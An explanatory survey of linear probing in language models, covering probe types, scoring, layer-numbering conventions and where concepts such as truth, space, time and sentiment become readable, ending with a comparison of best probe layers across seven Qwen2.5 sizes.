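# Where in a language model concepts are most linearly readable, and whether the best layer carries over between model sizes

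## How a concept is read from a layer, and how depth is compared across models

A linear probe is a small classifier, or sometimes a regression, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to predict the next word of a text. The language model itself doesn't change during this training. If the probe can then tell true statements from false ones, or predict a city's location, for examples outside its training data, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers use probes to study what models represent. Safety teams also use them as monitors that take little compute, for instance to flag harmful requests while a model is running.

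A language model is a stack of processing steps, called layers or blocks, and a probe usually reads a concept better from some layers than from others. Suppose a truth probe works best at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. In an 80-layer model, the best layer would be 50 if it stays at the same fraction of the depth, or 68 if it stays the same distance from the output. It might instead shift earlier or later as models grow, or depend so much on the concept that the layers have to be tested again. Experiments on this question use different probes, scores and ways of numbering layers, so this section first explains how these measurements are made.

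### The vector that a probe reads

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer then computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far:

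h(ℓ) = e + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ)

Here e is the embedding and u(k) is the update from layer k. Later layers take their input from this total. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces features that early layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read out. It takes this idea from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the same kind of probe can be used on all of them and the scores are comparable.

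There is one such vector per token, so researchers must choose which to read or how to combine them. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token of the text, which they found separated their labels better than taking the maximum over all tokens. Others average over the tokens. A single layer also has several places to read. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight, including the residual stream at the end of the block. Most studies of the best layer use the residual stream.

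### Three kinds of probe

When the target is a number, such as a date or a latitude, the usual probe is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and artworks through models of Meta's Llama-2 family and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. Stack those vectors as the rows of a matrix A and put the true coordinates or dates in Y. The probe is the weight matrix W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², and it has a closed form:

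W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples.

For yes/no labels the standard choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(yes) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training picks w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels, again usually with a penalty on w. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) read the last token of the prompt and try eight penalty strengths. Their probe for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the vector.

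The third kind needs no training loop at all. Take the average activation of the positive examples, subtract the average of the negative ones, and use the result as the direction:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call the difference of class means a mass-mean probe, and they argue for it with a case where logistic regression finds the wrong direction. If truth lies along one direction in the activations and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. This helps it classify that dataset, but its weights no longer point in the direction of truth, whereas the difference of means does not tilt. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance (Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), known as linear discriminant analysis) adds the tilt,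 and Sadeghi and Becker study the range of directions between the difference of means and this tilted version.

The choice of probe often matters less for plain classification. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a similar linear classifier performed best at classifying truth, while difference-of-means probes were reasonable and small neural networks were weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark found that small neural networks improved very little on linear probes.

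### Scoring a probe, one layer at a time

All of these scores come from held-out data, examples that played no part in fitting the probe. For numeric targets the score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe, at 60% of the depth of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, reached 0.911 for places around the world but only 0.359 for places within New York City, most of them obscure.

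The common score for yes/no labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (0.3 is below 0.9), so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits difference-of-means probes, which have no natural threshold. Small differences near 1 can be important. A step from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the remaining error, so Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC. When most layers score 0.98 or more, the differences between them are so small that it is hard to say which layer is best.

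A layer sweep repeats the procedure at every layer, or at an even sample of layers, and plots the scores. The practice goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost continuously, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block measured.

By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can add information about the input. The rise in probe accuracy with depth therefore measures how far the network has rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Even a small untrained network did some of this, as its random layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. This is a good reason to compare a probe's score with a stronger baseline than random guessing.

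Alain and Bengio probed for the same labels their networks had learned to output, so unsurprisingly the probes were most accurate on the last layers. A language model learns to predict the next token, and representing truth or sentiment at most helps it do that. Probe accuracy for these concepts can rise, flatten and fall again before the output, in which case identifying the best layer takes some care.

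### Peak, onset, plateau, centre of mass

Take an invented ten-layer model and a probe with these AUROCs:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The peak is the layer with the highest score, which here is layer 7, or 70% of the depth. The onset is the first layer to pass a stated threshold. It is layer 5, or 50%, for a threshold of 0.90, and layer 4 for 0.85. The plateau is the run of layers that score within a small margin of the best, and a margin of 0.02 gives layers 5 to 8.

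The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by score. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, use it alongside the peak:

centre of mass = Σ ℓ·a(ℓ) / Σ a(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ. For the invented curve this is 48.82 / 8.40, or about 5.8, which is 58% of the depth.

The same curve can therefore be summarised as "50%", "58%" or "70%", and someone comparing an onset from one paper with a peak from another would find a disagreement that isn't there. The peak is also the least stable of the four measures. Here the best layer leads by 0.01, a margin that a different sample of test examples could easily reverse. The centre of mass, by contrast, moves too little. A flat curve over ten layers has its centre at 5.5, and because even a useless probe scores about 0.5, every real curve's centre is pulled towards that middle. Subtracting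 0.5 from each score first moves the centre of the invented curve from 5.8 to 6.3. Diera and Scherp found centres of mass near the middle for every word relation they tested, in models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, while the peaks varied without a consistent order. Some of the stability in the centres probably comes from how the measure is calculated.

Such choices can create a false trend across model sizes. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) assigned a depth to each of 17 concepts in eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. When it always used the shallowest candidate layer, the average depth fell from 0.627 in the smallest model to 0.412 in the largest, with several reversals in between. The paper attributed the direction of this apparent trend to the convention, not to the models.

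### Counting layers

Relative depth, a layer's position as a share of the whole stack, lets us compare a 32-layer model with an 80-layer one. The percentage depends on how layers are counted. If the count starts at 1 and the divisor is the number of layers L, layer 12 of 32 is at 12/32, or 37.5%. If the count starts at 0 and the divisor is L − 1, so that the first layer is at 0% and the last at 100%, layer 12 is at 12/31, or 38.7%. However, the layer with index 12 is the thirteenth layer. The twelfth has index 11 and is at 11/31, or 35.5%.

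Two other differences in convention make depths harder to compare. Some researchers count the embeddings as a layer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports an optimum at "0% depth" for one Pythia model, which is the embedding layer, though the researchers were unsure whether to believe this result. Others read the residual stream before a block instead of after it. Manek (2026) does this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, using probes for whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. His layer 1 is therefore the embedding vector, before any layer has processed it.

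The same vector, the one that leaves the twelfth block of a 32-layer model, gets these depths under four published set-ups:

| Set-up | First layer is number | Divisor | Reads the stream | Depth of that vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | 0 | L | after the block | 34.4% |
| Diera and Scherp | 0 | L − 1 | after the block | 35.5% |
| Odonnat and colleagues | 0 | L − 1 | after the block | 35.5% |
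| Manek | 1 | L | before the block | 40.6% |

Six percentage points is about five layers in an 80-layer model. That difference would go unnoticed on a broad plateau, but it matters a lot for claims about the first few layers or about small models. The gap between the two most common scales (ℓ/L, counting layers from 1, and index/(L − 1), counting from 0) is largest at the first layer, where it equals 1/L. The first layer is always at 0% on the second scale, but on the first scale it is at 17% in a six-layer model and 1.25% in an 80-layer model. A concept that always peaked in the first layer would therefore appear to move earlier as models grow if depth were measured on the first scale, but not on the second.

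Even when layers are counted consistently, relative depth is only a way to line up models. Layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily do the same work, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) notes when defining the measure.

### Readable and used

A high probe score means that a linear function of the activations predicts the label. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information. This limitation was also raised in the linguistics research where the method developed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers there trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may pick up something correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech, or that later layers may ignore the information it finds. A probe may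 also be flexible enough to fit noise, which researchers check with control tasks that use random labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe how their own probes could mislead. Suppose a model stores only which country a place is in, as one yes/no feature per country. A probe could learn to multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would predict latitude rather well, but only the probe would contain the latitudes. They tested this by leaving out whole countries when training the probes. The probes did worse on those countries but clearly better than chance, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

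Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues remove the property from the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. According to a later replication, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), researchers first check that the property is present, then remove it and test whether next-word prediction gets worse. The damage has to be greater than the damage from removing an equal amount of random information, and restoring the property should repair it. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation in BERT, an early language model, between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's predictions depended on it.

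Newer models show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time when the model had just answered wrongly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe for false premises in the Italian model Minerva-7B did best at 32% of the model's depth, with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing what the probe had found changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than an unrelated control did.

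Probes can still pick up information that models use. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a true statement about Toronto, copied the residual stream at one token and one layer into a run on a false statement about Chicago, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying at some positions shifted the answer a lot, and they took their probes from one group of those positions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into component features and switched off small groups of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

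Readability may be enough for a monitor, in which case the peak or the plateau is the right thing to look for. But readability is a poor guide for changing a model's behaviour, even within a single layer. Sadeghi and Becker compared reading a concept with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to push the output towards that concept. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best lay closer to the plain difference of means than the direction that read best.

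## Where truth, space, time and sentiment become readable

The argument about the best layer starts from a few experiments on places, dates, true and false statements, and film reviews. The earliest are from 2023 and used models now several generations old. Later work repeated some of the experiments on newer models and gives reason to doubt a few of the conclusions.

### Space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark probed every layer of nine models: Llama-2 with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, and six sizes of Pythia from 160M to 6.9B. They collected six datasets of names and headlines, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. Three datasets contain places in the world, the United States and New York City, and the probe predicts their latitude and longitude. For the other three, it predicts the year of death of historical figures, the release date of songs, films and books, and the publication date of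 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

R² followed roughly the same curve in all six sets, rising smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelling off. Larger models scored higher. The Llama models also did much better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama did better because Llama-2 trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on only 300 billion.

At 60% of the depth, the linear probe for the locations of places around the world reached an R² of 0.881 in Llama-2-7B, 0.896 in 13B and 0.911 in 70B. The probe for headline dates improved much more with model size, from 0.564 to 0.645 to 0.746. The world probe had little room to improve, presumably because even the 7B model was trained on a lot of text about well-known cities and landmarks, whereas dating a headline takes knowledge of many separate events.

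The 60% depth is a point on the plateau, so these numbers don't show that space and time peak there. Because the comparison holds relative depth fixed while model size varies, it can show that larger models have better representations but not whether the best layer moves. The plateau does seem to start around the halfway point in models from the smallest Pythia to the 70B Llama. But this describes smooth curves without a stated threshold, so a plateau that started at 45% in one model and 55% in another would fit the description equally well.

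When a linear probe's score levels off, later layers could still be adding information that only a nonlinear probe can extract. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons, and its results at 60% depth show no sign of this. It scored higher than the linear probe in nine of the 18 combinations of Llama-2 model and dataset, and lower in the other nine. Its largest gain was 0.020, and its largest loss was 0.097, for headlines in the 7B model, where it probably overfitted.

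The scores depend somewhat on the text around the name. Putting a question about latitude and longitude before a place name made little or no difference to the 70B model's scores, but putting ten random tokens there clearly lowered them. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, though by less. For headlines, reading the full stop after the headline instead of its last word improved the scores notably. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as a sign that models store some summary of a sentence at its closing punctuation.

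Time also seems to generalise better than space. Gurnee and Tegmark repeated their left-out-country test on dates by leaving out whole centuries. For each name, their error measure is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the average error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe seems to read a fairly general timeline but to have partly memorised the map.

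All of these are base models from 2023. The results can't show whether later training to follow instructions would shift the plateau.

### Truth

Unlike the latitude of a place, truth is a property of a whole statement, so a model can't represent it before reading the last word. Marks and Tegmark therefore first looked for the tokens whose activations influence the model's answer. In a copying experiment on Llama-2-13B, they found three clusters of these activations, one over the city's name, one over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and one at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They took the second cluster to be the truth representation and read it at the full stop, in the deepest layer of that cluster, which is layer 15 of 40 (38% depth) in the 13B model.

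So layer 15 came from an intervention on the model, not from the peak of a probe curve. Marks and Tegmark add that their plots look much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, which again suggests a plateau. The choice of token could matter more. At the last word, the activations sometimes varied most with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

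To see when truth appears, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and doesn't use the labels. True and false statements separated rapidly in the early-middle layers, but later for more complex statements, such as two claims joined by "and". This test is stricter than a probe, which can find a truth direction that accounts for very little of the variation. Principal component analysis reveals truth only once it is one of the largest differences between statements, so it probably shows truth appearing later than a probe would on the same data.

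Negated statements give good reason to doubt that early layers represent truth. Marks and Tegmark compared statements like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with the same statements plus "not". In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for the plain statements is opposite to the one for the negated statements. The two directions are roughly at right angles at layer 12 (30% of the way through the model) and line up in later layers. A feature for "these two words go together" would produce the early pattern. Tokyo goes with Japan whether or not the sentence contains "not", so the feature would mark true plain statements and false negated ones.

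The way models represent truth also varies with their size. For comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the 7B model's activations cluster by surface features, for example whether the word "eighty" occurs. In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separate, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, they separate along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop more general notions of truth as they grow, and perhaps also as text passes through the layers of a single model.

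*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides a check on the 13B result. The study trained logistic-regression probes at every layer of nine models from three families (Google's Gemma, Llama-2 and Alibaba's Qwen), and its nine datasets included Marks and Tegmark's plain city statements. On these statements, the probe's accuracy in Llama-2-13B was 0.481 at the first layer, 0.985 at a quarter of the depth, 0.993 at half and 0.990 at the last layer. Their truth is readable by about layer 10, well before layer 15, and stays readable to the end. However, layer 10 comes before the point where plain and negated statements share a direction, so the early probe may well be detecting whether the city and the country go together rather than whether the statement is true.

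Accuracy on Counterfact, a collection of more varied factual claims, peaks in the middle layers instead of levelling off early, even though both datasets use the labels "true" and "false". In Llama-2-13B, accuracy was 0.763 at a quarter of the depth, 0.812 at half and 0.760 at the last layer. In Gemma-7B, it was 0.696, 0.835 and 0.729 at the same three depths.

Results on newer models also point to the middle layers. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B best predicted truth. Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on unseen statements, using activations from layer 12 of that model's 32 after some preprocessing and projection. They also studied negation, and concluded that truth takes up two dimensions of the activations, not a single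 direction.

Layer 12 of 32 and layer 15 of 40 are both at 37.5% of the depth. This match deserves little weight because the two layers come from different procedures, and because starting the count at 0 instead of 1 changes either figure by about three percentage points.

*How Context Shapes Truth* extends the evidence to four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The researchers gave each model a claim on a topic such as politics, science or the plot of a film, and told it to support or refute the claim. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, to predict whether that answer would be true or false. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. The researchers report this for every model and dataset in an appendix, but in the main text they write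 only that it "often" happens.

In a related measurement, they subtracted the activation for each claim's false answer from the activation for its true one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. In the early layers the angle is close to 90 degrees, so the vectors point in almost unrelated directions. In Llama and Mistral it starts to fall around layer 9 and is smallest near layer 15, which is 47% of the way through Llama's 32 layers and 38% through Mistral's 40. In Qwen and SmolLM, which have 36 layers each, the angle stays large until layers 14 to 16 and is smallest between layers 20 and 25 (56% to 69%). When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, the angle grew again in the later layers of every model except SmolLM.

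The researchers conclude that larger models get through the early phase in fewer layers. But the two smaller models have more layers than Llama-3.1-8B, and the four come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. The angle also reflects more than truth. For any one claim, the true answer is always the supporting one or always the refuting one, so both vectors also contain the difference between supporting and refuting. If the model encodes that difference the same way with and without the passage, the angle shrinks even if truth has nothing to do with it. The probes are better evidence because they have to work across many claims, some true and some false.

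### Sentiment and toxicity

Research on sentiment gave an early finding about which token to read. Tigges and colleagues (2023) noticed that models collect information about a clause at the punctuation that ends it, according to Marks and Tegmark, who saw the same behaviour with truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* cites *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), which Tigges co-wrote, as part of the evidence that models represent high-level concepts as directions.

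Jin and colleagues report probe accuracy by layer on two sets of film reviews, STSA (short extracts) and IMDb. In Llama-2-13B, STSA accuracy rose from 0.697 at the first layer to 0.930 at a quarter of the depth, then stayed between 0.935 and 0.939 at every later depth listed, including the last layer. IMDb accuracy was just as flat, at 0.942 by a quarter of the depth and 0.946 at the end. In Gemma-7B, STSA accuracy rose slightly later, reaching 0.890 at a quarter of the depth and 0.929 at half. These results suggest that sentiment is readable early and remains so.

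Accuracy alone can make a concept seem unreadable at a layer where it is already readable. In the same data, the STSA probe at a quarter of Llama-2-7B's depth had an accuracy of 0.513, close to chance, but an AUROC of 0.913. The probe ranked positive reviews above negative ones quite well, but its threshold was in the wrong place, so it labelled almost everything positive.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) seems to contradict this picture. The paper compares toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning (questions that take several steps rather than a single fact) in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). For each concept, it computes a difference-of-means direction from last-token activations on 10,000 short texts. In Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness was strongest in the middle of the network, with its key layer at 14 (54% of the way through). Toxicity had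 its key layer at 22 (85%), and sentiment also consolidated late.

The disagreement mostly disappears once we look at how they chose the key layer, which they call the belief point. It is the layer at which the average probe score of the positive examples makes its largest single jump, as long as accuracy there is also close to its peak. The probe score is the projection of the activation onto the probe direction:

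S = w·h

If every activation vector doubled in length from one layer to the next, the score would double, but the probe would classify exactly as well. So the score can jump at a late layer even if the concept was already readable at an early one. Palit and colleagues acknowledge this. They deliberately avoided the layer with the highest accuracy, because a layer can reach high accuracy just by carrying forward what earlier layers wrote. They wanted the layer where the model is still building the concept.

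The belief point for toxicity is at 85% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B and at layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, but Palit and colleagues also found toxicity linearly readable from early layers in both models. They traced the probe's score back to small, interpretable features inside the model, and two features from the first layer accounted for most of the toxicity signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The dataset pairs each toxic sentence with a cleaned-up version on the same topic, which keeps a probe from relying on the topic but evidently not from relying on swear words.

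The most informative feature in Palit and colleagues' sentiment probe probably detects that a text is a film review, since it was active in 87 of 100 texts and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Another feature, in layer 6, responds to superlatives of praise, even when they are just part of a name. Palit and colleagues think that judging a review takes information from the whole sentence, including negation and metaphor, and that their features capture only part of it. This is a plausible reason for sentiment to keep developing after a probe can already read it.

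The evidence for truthfulness is weaker. In Llama-3.2-1B, the belief point for truthfulness is layer 1. Removing the features that only the truthfulness probe used barely changed the truthfulness score, and Palit and colleagues attribute the weak truthfulness and sentiment curves to how little a model of that size encodes. If a model hardly represents a concept, the "best layer" for that concept is not meaningful. In Gemma-2-2B, the same removal lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8, but it also changed the model's next word in 25% of cases. For toxicity, the score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word never changed.

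In Gemma-2-2B, the set of features behind a probe's score also levels off. It changes quickly from one layer to the next at first, then settles between about layers 8 and 12. From there on, neighbouring layers share roughly 90% of these features.

### From words to abstract concepts

The idea that connects these results is that models handle simple properties in shallow layers and abstract ones in deeper layers. Jin and colleagues make this claim most directly, under the name "concept depth". They sorted their nine datasets into easy and complex tasks, with hate speech, film reviews and city facts among the easy ones. The complex ones are Counterfact, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several unstated facts) and Coinflip (is the coin still heads up after these people did or didn't flip it?). These are the accuracies for seven of the datasets in Llama-2-13B:

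| Dataset | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.481 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.732 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| STSA (film reviews) | 0.697 | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| HateEval (hate speech) | 0.719 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.835 |
| Counterfact | 0.486 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
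| StrategyQA | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.693 |
| Coinflip | 0.475 | 0.530 | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.645 |

The complex tasks become readable deeper in the model, but the difference shows more in where scores rise and later fall than in where they peak. The four easy tasks are within 0.01 of their best score by a quarter of the depth and then barely change. The three complex tasks score clearly better at half the depth than at a quarter, and later get worse. In Gemma-7B, StrategyQA and Coinflip scored highest at 67% of the depth, with 0.733 and 0.880. "Deeper" here means half to two-thirds of the way through, and no complex task in either model scored best at the last layer.

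The division into easy and complex datasets is less reliable than it looks, because Jin and colleagues based it partly on the probe results. They count a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in the early or middle layers. They also ranked difficulty independently, by asking three language models to answer the questions directly, and this ranking doesn't quite match the division. Coinflip was hardest, with an average accuracy of 0.592, but the next hardest were CommonClaim (general-knowledge statements) at 0.649 and Sarcasm at 0.660, both from the easy group. The models did better on StrategyQA (0.697) and Counterfact (0.713), which are in the complex group.

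Jin and colleagues describe CommonClaim as stable from the early layers, but it probably becomes readable later. In Llama-2-13B, probe accuracy barely changes, from 0.741 at the first layer to 0.758 at half the depth. However, the F1 score, which is close to zero when a probe finds almost none of the positive examples, was 0.034 at the first layer. The probe must have answered "no" to nearly everything, which still gives an accuracy of about 0.74 because about three in four labels in the dataset are "no". By half the depth, F1 had risen from 0.034 to 0.515 and AUROC from 0.620 to 0.751, so the concept did become more readable with depth.

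The two summary measures also need care. The "jumping point" is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. If accuracy climbs from 0.50 to 0.90 in four equal steps, the first step qualifies (0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2). If the same climb takes ten equal steps, the largest ratio is 0.54 / 0.50 = 1.08, so there is no jumping point. Deeper models spread their gains over more layers, so they are more likely to have no jumping point.

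The "converging point" is meant to mark where the accuracy curve flattens. As printed, the formula picks the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which is the end of the model if the curve stays flat. The published converging points are often early, so they were probably calculated differently. Jin and colleagues conclude from these points that larger models in a family converge earlier, with exceptions such as Coinflip in the Qwen models. That result is hard to assess without knowing the exact rule used.

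When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string like "aaa" in front of film reviews and headlines, probe accuracy on Gemma-2B rose at later layers. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits had a similar effect, while 16 bits made little difference. The string's effect is consistent with the finding that random tokens hurt the place and date probes. Accuracy can therefore start rising at different layers in two sweeps of the same model just because the prompts differ.

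Other evidence for the ordering is suggestive. Statements joined by "and" separate later in Llama-2, which fits the ordering. The features that Palit and colleagues describe in Gemma-2-2B also fit, with slurs at layer 0, words of praise at layer 6, place names and news-style factual claims at layer 9, and comparisons such as "formal or casual" at layer 11. But these are selected examples, and one of the truthfulness features is in layer 1. *How Context Shapes Truth* cites *Echoes of BERT* (Li and Subramani, 2025) for a link between early layers and syntax, and other work for the view that middle layers encode meaning and late layers prepare the next token.

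However, Diera and Scherp found no consistent order among the peaks for different word relations. The belief points in Gemma-2-2B are in the opposite order, with toxicity, the concept most closely tied to individual words, coming much later than truthfulness. A reasonable reading is that word-level properties become readable earlier, but that peaks and jumps in the score are poor evidence of the order because these properties stay readable for so many layers.

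The table below compares the readings. Each percentage is the published layer number, or the sampled depth, as a share of the model's layers. For the models with 26 to 40 layers, shifting the layer numbering by one changes the percentage by 2.5 to 4 points.

| Concept | Models | Readout | Onset or peak, as a share of depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space and time | Llama-2 7B to 70B, Pythia 160M to 6.9B | Last token of the name | Plateau from about 50% | Gurnee and Tegmark |
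| Truth, simple statements | Llama-2-13B | Full stop after the statement | 38% (chosen by intervention) | Marks and Tegmark |
| Truth, city statements | Llama-2-13B | One vector per prompt | Accuracy of 0.985 by 25%, then flat | Jin and colleagues |
| Truth, varied facts | Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B | One vector per prompt | Best at 50% of the depths listed | Jin and colleagues |
| Truth, simple statements | Llama-3-8B | Layer activations after projection | 38% | Keller and Eisenmann, on Bürger and colleagues |
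| Truth of the coming answer | Four models, 3B to 12B | Last token of the prompt | Peak in the middle layers | *How Context Shapes Truth* |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B | Last token | 54% (largest jump in score) | Palit and colleagues |
| Sentiment | Llama-2-13B | One vector per prompt | Accuracy of 0.93 or more by 25%, then flat | Jin and colleagues |
| Sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | Last token | Later layers (largest jump in score) | Palit and colleagues |
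| Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B | Last token | Readable from early layers; largest jump in score at 85% | Palit and colleagues |
| Multi-step questions | Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B | One vector per prompt | Best at 50% and 67% respectively | Jin and colleagues |

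## The view that the best layer sits at a steady share of depth

Transformers of different sizes all take in tokens, work out what the tokens mean in context and predict the next one. If a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers, each stage should take up about the same share of the depth in every model. The best layer for a concept would then stay at the same relative depth.

The plateau for places and dates starts about halfway through the layers in models from 160 million to 70 billion parameters, which fits this view. But a plateau doesn't identify a single best layer, and most results on truth and sentiment come from studies of only one or two models. A better test keeps the concept, data and probe the same and changes only the size of the model.

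### Seven sizes of one model

Wu and Wei ran such a test in an appendix to their work on how probe error falls as models grow. They used 100,000 labelled statements to train a last-token probe on each layer of seven Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters.

The statements come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. Wu and Wei wrote each fact as a sentence using a fixed template for its type, then made a false version by swapping in an answer that is true of someone else. For example, the false version of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" ends in "United States Marine Corps". A probe can't succeed by learning which phrases sound false, because "United States Marine Corps" also appears in true statements about other people. The test statements also cover types of fact that are missing from the training statements, so the probe can't rely on a cue that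 works for only one type.

A few cues remained. For example, when the fact is a person's given name, the spelling often reveals the answer (the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi). A classifier that saw each statement without its twin reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this type of fact.

A peak is also easier to locate on a hard dataset. Wu and Wei found that a classifier using only the words and two-word phrases in a text reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 public safety datasets they checked. On half of them, a probe that read all the layers of Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more after only 32 labelled examples. Scores can differ much more between layers on the truth dataset.

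The table shows the best layers. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The last column shows how much higher the probe's error (1 − AUROC) was at the last layer than at the best one.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 66.7% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64.3% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75.0% | 0.056 |
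| 7B | 28 | 19 | 67.9% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 64.6% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70.3% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80.0% | 0.018 |

The best layer was between 64% and 80% of the depth at every size, with an average of 70%. The error at the first layer was between 0.40 and 0.48, which is close to guessing. The error rose between the best layer and the last in all seven models.

The Qwen2.5 family is a good test because its layer counts don't always rise with model size. The 7B model has about five times as many parameters as the 1.5B model, but both have 28 layers, and their best layers are 19 and 18, respectively. The 3B model is smaller than the 7B model but has 36 layers, and its best layer is 27. Across the family, the best layer rises whenever the layer count does, so it seems to depend on the number of layers and very little on the number of parameters.

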